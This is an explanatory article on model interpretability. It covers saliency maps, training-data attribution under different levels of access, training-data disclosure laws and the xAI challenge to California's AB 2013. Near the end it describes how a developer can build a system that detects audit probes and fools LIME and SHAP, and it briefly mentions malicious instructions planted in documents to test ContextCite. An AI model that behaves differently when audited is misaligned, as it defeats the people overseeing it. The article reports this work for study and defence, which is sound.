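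Contribution and sensitivity can even have opposite signs. The three-point model y = θx stopped after two training steps, at θ = 1.68. Repeating both steps without the point C gives 1.08, so including C raised θ by 0.60. But if training continues from 1.68 until the loss reaches its minimum, θ reaches 2 with all three points and 3 without C, so including C lowers θ by 1.00. Both answers are correct, and someone with the training code can compute either one, but the final model and the data alone are enough only for the second.

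Wei and colleagues tested how closely eight gradient-based methods matched the results of further training on tables, images and text. Methods that only compare gradients could match those results well at first but became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best. A user with a downloaded model may therefore gain little from using the Hessian for questions about a small amount of extra training.

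### Do both tools need the full training data?

A saliency map needs no training data. A doctor could make a plain gradient map with the classifier's parameter file and one X-ray. She would need training data only to choose certain baselines or run certain checks, such as the label test.

An influence function needs training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, define attribution as a calculation that takes a query, a training set and a trained model, and returns a score for each training example. An example missing from the set gets no score, however much it influenced the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard missing data as a more serious obstacle than a missing model, and don't study that case.

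A search over part of the training data still produces a ranking, but the ranking doesn't show what is missing. Suppose an outsider has a random 1% of a model's training texts. This sample has a 1% chance of including the most influential text for a given answer, and about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten most influential. If it includes none of them, the search still ranks some text first, and that text may look plausible.

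Influence functions can be used without the full training data, despite the common claim that they require it. EK-FAC estimates the curvature from a sample, and a user can score whichever examples she has. A publisher who downloads an open-weight model could calculate gradients for its own books and, with a reasonable estimate of the Hessian, rank those books against each other, but it could not tell whether they mattered more than other publishers' books.

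The scores also would not establish that the developer had used the books. The formula gives a score to any text, including one that the model was not trained on. For such a text, the score estimates what would happen if the developer added it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues point to another family of methods, called membership inference, for determining whether a text was in the training data.

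### Four kinds of release

| Release | Examples in late 2026 | What the user has | Saliency methods that run | Training data methods that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Claude Fable 5, Grok | Outputs, sometimes with probabilities | Masking | None in the requirements table |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8, Mistral Medium 3.5 | Weights | All | Influence functions and gradient similarity, for texts the user already has |
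| Fully open | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus | Weights, training data and code, often with checkpoints | All | Most, computing power permitting |
| In-house | The developer's copy of its own model | Everything the developer kept | All | All, if the records are complete |

#### API only

The strongest models are available only through an API, a service that lets other people's software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September 2026 with closed models in the top four places and open-weight models in the next four.

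A user who tests a model through an API may also be testing the filters on its input and output. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot study these filters separately from the rest of the system. If deleting one word turns an answer into a refusal, the deletion may have changed the model's response or only triggered a filter.

Many APIs also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. These customers have every example from the last stage of training but no gradients, so they still cannot compute an ordinary influence function.

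#### Open-weight

Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) lists the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the leading open models. Anyone with enough hardware can run every saliency method on them. Influence functions also need training data, which open weights don't include. Users can still study any fine-tuning they do themselves, as Kowal and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen models.

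A developer's release policy can change from one version to the next. Mistral offered Medium 3 only through an API but released the weights of Medium 3.5 under a licence with special terms based on a company's revenue.

#### Fully open

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the weights, data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. EleutherAI, a research group, designed its Pythia models for studying training, and published 154 checkpoints for each model along with the order of its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland has since trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

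With such a model, researchers can search the whole training set for influential texts, compare gradients across checkpoints and retrain on altered data. MAGIC may still not work unless the developer planned for it before training.

Few releases are this complete still. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it doesn't require the data themselves. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided all of this information.

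#### In-house

A developer can run any of the methods on its own model if it kept the training data and records. It may not have all of these, though. For example, a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model has only the data from its own stage of training.

Computing power is the other limit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that the final pretraining run for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $2 million. Testing the effect of a single pretraining text by leave-one-out retraining would therefore cost about $2 million, and more if the developer repeated the run to average out randomness.

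### What developers disclose about their data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on how much they publish about their main models. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but Wan and colleagues changed most of the indicators and made several stricter.

Five indicators cover the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the company describes it well enough for someone else to replicate it. The 13 companies averaged 15% on these indicators, the lowest average of any area in the index, and eight of them scored zero. The companies averaged 31% on another 12 indicators, which cover how they acquired their data. The table shows nine of the companies.

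| Company and model | Release | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open weights | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open weights | 92% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open weights | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | API | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | API | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open weights | 17% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open weights | 17% | 20% |
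| OpenAI, o3 | API | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | API | 0% | 0% |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned their 20% from a single point, for stating how much data they used. So companies that publish their weights often reveal little more about their data than companies that don't. At least 11 of the 13 companies scored nothing for third-party access. IBM was the only company to name its licensed data sources, and the only one to release its training code.

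High scores would not mean that a company had disclosed enough to compute an influence function either. The indicators on data acquisition mostly measure whether a company discloses its five largest sources of each kind of data, so AI21 Labs could score 92% without releasing any training text.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. It also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% for 2025.

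### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a detailed summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, such as by listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in prose.

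California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to the state's residents, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially updated them since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics that a developer must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
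- the number and kinds of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed if the datasets keep changing
- whether the data include copyrighted or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected and first used the data
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why

The law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as about 2018. xAI's disclosure also uses broad categories. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings might learn from it a source and a collection period to check, but she could not look up the drawing.

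#### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is unconstitutionally vague. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of its arguments (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*) and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime.

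The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the First Amendment. The district court used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten other laws that require AI developers to disclose information, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

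### Why a summary is not enough for an influence function

An influence function needs the gradient of the loss on each training example it scores. Computing that gradient requires the example itself, so a description such as "public web pages collected since 2018" is not enough.

Even an unusually precise summary leaves the scores undetermined. Suppose the developer of the three-point model publishes its parameter, θ = 2, and this summary of its data: three points with x values of 1, 1 and 2, and an average y value of 3. The original dataset fits this description, but so does another one:

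| | Original dataset | Alternative dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (1, 1), (1, 5), (2, 3) | (1, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) |
| Fitted θ | 2 | 2 |
| Hessian | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients at θ = 2 | 1, −3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| Influence scores for the query (1, 0) | 0.33, −1.00, 0.67 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 |

The original dataset and the alternative give the same fitted model and the same Hessian. But the formula predicts that removing the first point would raise the query's loss with the original dataset and lower it with the alternative. So someone with only the summary and the model can't determine even the sign of the score. For a language model, far more datasets could fit the same summary.

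A summary may help an outsider find part of the data. If it names a public dataset, the outsider can download that dataset and score its contents. But the developer may have filtered the texts, reformatted them or removed duplicates before training, and an outsider who doesn't know these steps would score texts that differ from the ones used in training. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they processed the data, but not to release the software they used.

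Such laws barely help with saliency maps, because neither a summary nor a training set supplies an input gradient. A tester might find a possible shortcut in a summary, such as a hospital tag that appears in one source of X-rays, and could then check for it by editing an image and comparing the outputs.

### Why developers withhold data and weights

#### Copyright

Wan and colleagues think lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, since a list of sources could be used as evidence against them. These lawsuits can be expensive, and Anthropic settled one with authors for $1.5 billion. But the same lawsuits could have discouraged IBM, which still scored full marks on data. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have a real choice about whether to disclose.

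The risk of being sued is also a weak public argument for secrecy, because the people who would sue have some of the best reasons to want the information. But it does explain why voluntary disclosure may not improve, since even a company that believes its use of copyrighted books is lawful faces the cost of defending it in court.

#### Trade secrets and copying by rivals

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the commercial case. Developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources that their competitors have overlooked, because a model with unusual training data can respond in ways that others can't. Rivals could use details of the datasets to replicate xAI's models or improve their own. Consumers, in xAI's view, care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its data. The company treats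 even the sources, sizes and types of its datasets as secret. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only those who need the data for approved purposes know where the company stores them.

California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to the ingredient list on a food label and note that the law does not ask for source code or weights. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

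Judge Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he found xAI's description of its secrets too general and abstract to support its claim. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, also expresses doubt that the claim will succeed. Its author knows of no case in which anyone has won by arguing that forced disclosure of a trade secret is automatically a taking of property.

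These replies to the trade-secret argument work well for summaries of training data, which, like an ingredient label, do not let a rival copy the recipe. They work less well for influence functions, which need the full training set, because releasing it would give a rival most of what xAI says it wants to protect. Someone who asks for the full data therefore needs a different answer, such as limiting access to a few people under strict conditions.

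The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Journalists and researchers can read summaries of training data on behalf of consumers who may never read them.

#### Personal data

Developers train on conversations with their users as well as on web pages, and both can contain private information. A hospital that supplied X-rays for training could not simply publish them so that a doctor could trace one prediction back to the training data. Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold training data, because it protects people other than the developer and its critics. It is little reason to withhold a summary, which can disclose that a dataset contains personal information without revealing any of it.

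Secrecy can also hide harm to the people in the data. Whitmer and Rashkovich give the example of a widely used image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The public learned of it only because outsiders could examine the dataset. The case also shows a risk of open release, since a public dataset can spread illegal material to everyone who downloads it.

#### Misuse and security

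Developers have further reasons to withhold weights. A company cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, and a rival or a criminal can adapt them. Casper and colleagues recommend white-box access partly because it lets auditors attack a model more efficiently and fine-tune it to bring out dormant harmful abilities. People who want to misuse the model would gain the same advantages from having its weights.

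A saliency map requires much less access than a copy of the weights, so this argument does not rule out returning a gradient for a single input. Gradients still carry some risk, because many of the strongest attacks use them to find small changes to an input that make a model misbehave. A developer might reasonably offer them to approved auditors rather than to every customer.

Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The researchers think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security, though they sometimes cite security when declining to publish other information.

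#### Other objections

Some developers argue that outsiders don't need access to a system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is more persuasive for performance, which testers can measure from outputs, than for why a system produced a particular output.

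Companies gave various reasons for declining to take part in the transparency index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

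## Can a saliency map be made without the model's internals?

Someone with only black-box access can make a saliency map by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Most of these methods hide parts of the input, so they measure the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small one. These methods need no backward pass, but they can take thousands of queries.

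The function from the discussion of saturation shows how they work:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁) + 0.1·x₂

At (2, 3) the plain gradient gives x₁ a score of zero. Suppose an outsider can only query the function, and hides a feature by setting it to 0. There are four possible results:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | 1.3 |
| Shown | Hidden | 1 |
| Hidden | Shown | 0.3 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 |

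### Occlusion

The simplest method hides one part at a time:

score for part i = f(x) − f(x with part i hidden)

This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.3. For an X-ray, the user could cover one square patch at a time with grey and record how much the probability of pneumonia falls.

Occluding one region at a time fails when another region is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two cloudy patches on an X-ray is visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering either patch alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero. Detecting their effect requires covering both at once.

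### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of pixels. Each mask M has a value of 1 where it shows a pixel and 0 where it hides one. With N masks, the score is

S(pixel) = 1/(N × p) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(pixel)

where p is the share of pixels that a mask shows on average, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score as the average output when the mask shows the pixel. If the four combinations in the example are equally likely, x₁ scores (1.3 + 1)/2 = 1.15 and x₂ scores (1.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.8. A feature with no effect would score 0.65, the average of all four outputs, so only the differences between scores are informative. The two cloudy patches would each score 1, against 0.75 for an irrelevant patch.

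Hiding each pixel independently would require far too many masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's output sharply. RISE therefore makes each mask by generating a small random grid, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. The resulting saliency maps are smooth but rather blurry.

In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but checking this would require access to that data.

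### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model g to the network's outputs for altered copies x′ of the input. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it minimises

Σ π(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Here π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity in the simple model g, such as the number of non-zero weights. This model is usually linear, and its weights are the scores. For images, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into "superpixels" and hides whole groups. Without the penalty, a linear model fits all four outputs in the two-input example exactly and gives scores of 1 and 0.3.

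No linear model exactly fits the X-ray with two cloudy patches. If all four combinations have equal weight, each patch scores 0.5. If copies close to the original have much more weight, both scores approach zero, as they do with occlusion. The choice of π can therefore determine whether LIME detects a backup.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the n parts of the input:

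φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible. The formula is equivalent to revealing the parts in every possible order and averaging the change in output when part i appears. Whichever cloudy patch appears first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

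Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 2ⁿ queries for an image divided into n patches, or about 10⁵⁹ for 196 patches. In practice, the user samples random orders in which to add the patches, and 100 orders take about 19,500 queries for the same image. Kernel SHAP, a common version, instead fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but takes its weights from game theory.

### Estimating the gradient

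An outsider can also estimate the gradient with respect to the input by changing one value at a time by a small amount δ:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x with δ added to xᵢ) − f(x))/δ

The method of finite differences approximates a gradient saliency map by changing one input value at a time and measuring how much the model's output score changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so the map takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. At ten queries per second, that is just over four hours. With white-box access, one backward pass gives the gradient map.

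Rounding is another obstacle. If brightening a pixel by 0.1 raises the output from 0.950 to 0.952, an API that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.95 both times. A larger δ would produce a visible change, but the result would approximate the gradient less closely. Even a perfect estimate of the gradient would give x₁ a score of zero at (2, 3).

Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, reduce the number of queries by adding random noise to every pixel at once:

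gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(x + εₖ) × εₖ/σ²

where the noise εₖ has standard deviation σ. If the output tends to be higher when the noise brightens a pixel, that pixel gets a positive entry. Their method, GEEX, also spreads the queries along a path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does, to deal with saturation.

A deletion test compared GEEX, RISE and LIME, with 5,000 queries per image for each method. The score is the average share of the output lost as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better.

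| Method | Access | Handwritten digits | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.795 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.400 |

GEEX matched Integrated Gradients on the digits, which have 784 pixels, but fell behind on photographs with 268,203 input values. More queries narrowed the gap. The test for photographs replaced pixels with those from a blurred version of the image. When Cai and Wunder used random noise instead, GEEX scored 0.906 against 0.916 for Integrated Gradients, and LIME overtook RISE.

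### How many queries a map takes

The table compares the computation needed for one 224 × 224 colour image. The figure of 5,000 comes from Cai and Wunder's tests, and users can choose a higher or lower number.

| Method | Queries | Smallest part it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion on a 14 × 14 grid | 196, plus 1 for the original | A patch of 16 × 16 pixels |
| Greedy search over 64 regions | About 4,000 | A region |
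| RISE, LIME or GEEX | 5,000 | A pixel, or a superpixel for LIME |
| Shapley values for 196 patches, 100 orders | About 19,500 | A patch of 16 × 16 pixels |
| Finite differences | 150,529 | One colour value of one pixel |

Occlusion takes little compute because its map is coarse. With 16 × 16 patches, it could show that the lower left lung mattered, but not whether the network responded to the edge or the texture of a cloudy area.

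When a coarse map is enough, methods that only query the model can do better than methods that use its gradients. The greedy search in the table beat two white-box methods in Gu and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests. They also developed a faster search, TRACE, for users who want a small set of important regions instead of a full ranking. TRACE samples random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps those that make the chosen answer most probable, and samples more sets like them.

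TRACE was tested on 270 questions about whether an object was in a picture, all of which Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly. Showing the model only the regions that TRACE selected corrected 94.4% of the answers. IGOS++, one of the two white-box methods, corrected 72.6%, even though it could try sets of many sizes. TRACE also took less time (15.8 seconds against 22.0) and used a fifth of the memory. It does need the probability of the answer, and optimising that probability directly helps it in this test.

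### Language models

For a language model, the user can remove a word or a sentence and measure how much less likely the original response R becomes:

score for sentence j = log P(R | full prompt) − log P(R | prompt without sentence j)

This takes one query per sentence, plus one for the full prompt. As with occlusion, it misses a fact that the prompt states twice.

#### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of queries by removing many sentences at once. They apply this to documents supplied with a question:

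1. Keep or drop each sentence at random, with equal chances.
2. Record the probability p of the original response, and convert it to y = log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat, then fit a linear model to the results.

The fit minimises

Σ (yₖ − b − w·vₖ)² + λ × Σ|wⱼ|

where vₖ records which sentences query k kept, b is a constant, and the weights w are the scores. The last term, known as the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough to find the two sentences that mattered among 98. Without the penalty, 32 results could not determine 98 weights.

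Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 queries, it matched or beat removing sentences one at a time, and it beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. When the team planted malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

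The method finds the sentences that led to a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model makes a statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly. A citation written by the model might instead point to a different sentence that happens to agree with the statement.

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up sentence removal by using a smaller model to discard unimportant sentences, which makes the scores less faithful.

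#### Replacing a token instead of deleting it

Shilpika and colleagues avoid leaving a gap in the text. They compare the response's probability under the full prompt with its average probability when one token could have been anything:

A = log (P(R | prompt) / Σ P(R | prompt with token t) × P(t | rest of the prompt))

The sum covers the model's whole vocabulary, and plausible replacements count for more. Suppose only two tokens fit a gap, they are equally plausible, and the response has a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the prompt contains the first token and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it contains the second.

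The team tried this on seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt labelled its text "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score in a small Llama model. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. This result is useful and required only output probabilities, but the experiments are small. The calculation is also demanding. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an exact calculation for a 20-token prompt would involve about a million versions of the prompt.

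Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to obtain when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's API. Anyone running the model locally could usually compute gradients too.

#### Working from text alone

If an API returns only text, the user has to compare the meaning of the responses. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted LIME to do this. They also trained a separate network to predict which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the response.

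The network learns in two stages. First, a scoring model learns to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, including pairs with some sentences missing. A smaller "interpreter" then learns to select the prompt sentences that the scoring model finds most compatible with the chosen output sentence. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, but using the interpreter takes none. LIME takes 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the interpreter needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

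To test both methods, the team asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model with only the selected sentences, then with only the others, and measured how well the original statement survived:

gap = survival with only the selected sentences − survival without them

They measured survival by whether the new text implies the original statement, how similar the closest sentence is in meaning, and how probable the original wording remains. They used the probabilities only to evaluate the methods. The table gives the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B.

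| Method | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, from text alone | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME beat the interpreter on all three measures, so the interpreter's main advantage is that it takes less compute. Simple word matching did worse than the interpreter on implication but much better on the other two measures, perhaps because the biographies often repeat the wording of the facts. Asking a model to explain itself was unreliable. Llama's explanations did worse than the interpreter's, but Gemma 2 9B's did better on implication (0.289 against 0.228).

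The interpreter also lacks the main strength of query methods, which is that they test what happens when the current prompt changes. It instead predicts influence from patterns in earlier responses.

#### What an API hides

If the model doesn't return probabilities, a user has to estimate them by running the same prompt many times. For a yes/no question, distinguishing a 95% chance of "yes" from a 90% chance takes about 220 runs of each version of the prompt, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Testing each sentence of a 15-sentence prompt would take about 3,500 runs. Longer answers almost never repeat word for word, so the user has to compare their meanings, which adds another source of error.

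A method can lose little by working without the model's probabilities. When Rezaee and colleagues gave LIME access to Llama's probabilities, LIME's gap on implication rose only from 0.131 to 0.149. But standard ContextCite needs the probability of a particular response, so it cannot run with an API that returns probabilities only for newly generated text.

An API may also hide the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which limits what a user can learn by changing the prompt. Suppose she deletes a patient's age and the recommended dose changes. The model may have used the age directly, or it may have used the age in a calculation in its reasoning and then copied the result. If she could see the reasoning and score the answer with that reasoning held fixed, she could keep the calculation, delete the age and check whether the dose still changed. Without the reasoning, she can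 measure only the total effect of the deletion. She also cannot score the reasoning, so she might never learn that the dose depended on an arithmetic mistake.

### How good is the evidence from queries?

When hiding a patch lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.40, the change in the input certainly caused the drop. A gradient cannot show this. Query methods also work on any kind of model, including those without gradients, such as decision trees.

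But the drop may come from what replaced the patch. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network might classify an oval piece of a photograph revealed on a blank background as a balloon.

Queries also cannot distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs. This matters to an engineer who wants to find a faulty component, or to an auditor who suspects that a network detects something that has not yet affected its outputs.

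Related features can also hide an influence. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) use the example of a lender whose model ignores race but uses postcodes, in a city where the two are closely linked. Changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the model's output. Their method instead alters the other features just enough that nobody could predict race from them, then measures how much the model's accuracy falls. It needs a dataset of applicants but no access to the model beyond queries, and it describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset rather than one decision.

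#### Models built to fool the test

Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately mislead LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model with artificial inputs, which often look quite different from real ones. A developer can train a detector to recognise them and combine two models:

output = biased model's answer, if the input looks real; harmless model's answer, if it looks artificial

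In their experiments, the biased model judged criminal defendants purely by race. The combined system treated real defendants almost exactly as the biased model did, but LIME and SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless features. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to make the two methods harder to fool.

The attack relies on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so it doesn't defeat every black-box audit. An auditor who submitted real defendants' records and compared the outputs by race would see the bias, because the deception is only worthwhile if the system is biased on real inputs. But she would first have to suspect race, and a LIME or SHAP explanation would make that less likely. An auditor with white-box access could look for the component that detects artificial inputs.

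## Can training influence be estimated when the model or the data is missing?

An outsider can make a saliency map by changing an input and querying the model again, but she cannot change the training data through queries. To estimate influence, she needs a substitute for whatever is missing, which may be only the record of the training run, or may be the model or the data itself.

### When the training run is missing

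In the "final-model-only" setting that Wei and colleagues describe, users can measure the model's sensitivity to an example by training it further with and without that example. Doing this for every example takes too much computation, so in practice they rely on gradient-based scores.

Wei and colleagues showed that several of these scores approximate the effect of a small amount of further training. A linear approximation of the loss near the final parameters gives gradient similarity, and including the curvature of the loss gives a damped influence function.

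The earlier example with training examples P and Q shows why the two scores should be accurate at different times. The gradients with respect to the parameters are (1, 1) for the query, (3, 0) for P and (0, 2) for Q, and the curvature is 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Gradient similarity therefore ranks P first (3 against 2), while the influence function ranks Q first (2 against 1). After t further steps of size η, removing an example changes the query's loss by

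(query gradient × example gradient) × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)/h

where h is the curvature in the example's direction. The formula leaves out the common factor of 1/n and ignores the example's own small share of the curvature. The table uses η = 0.1 and gives the cosine similarity between each pair of scores and the true effects.

| Further steps | Effect of removing P | Effect of removing Q | Match with gradient similarity | Match with influence function |
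|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Until the loss stops changing | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

After one step, only the gradients matter. The parameters then settle quickly in the steep direction but keep moving in the flat one, so Q overtakes P.

Real networks followed only part of this pattern. Wei and colleagues used four tabular datasets, a set of small photographs and a set of film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 examples, one at a time, and averaged the effects over 100 random training orders. As in the example, gradient similarity became less accurate with more training, but influence functions never matched its early accuracy. One likely reason is that deep networks lack the example's exact Hessian and perfectly quadratic loss.

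The matches were much weaker for photographs and reviews than for tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that in those cases the scores may not resemble further training at all. TRAK also did poorly with only one trained model. A user with only the final model might therefore do better to run the further training herself for a few examples she already suspects. Wei and colleagues found that 10 or 20 random orders gave most of the benefit of 100. They leave open how much further training to do, and the table shows that the amount can change which example ranks first.

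### When the model is missing

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a proxy model on the same data and compute influence scores for the proxy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They computed TRAK scores on various proxies, then retrained ResNet-9 on 50 random subsets of the photographs to see how well the scores predicted the results. The table gives the linear datamodelling score (LDS), where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

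| Proxy | Parameters, relative to the target | LDS | LDS when the proxy also copies the target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same design | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9, smaller | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

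The proxy's design mattered more than its size. ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-9 have almost the same number of parameters, but the deeper ResNet-9's LDS is nearly three times as high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an outsider who knows the general type of network can guess the remaining details. The ResNet-18 result is a reason for caution, because someone who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily have picked ResNet-18 as the proxy.

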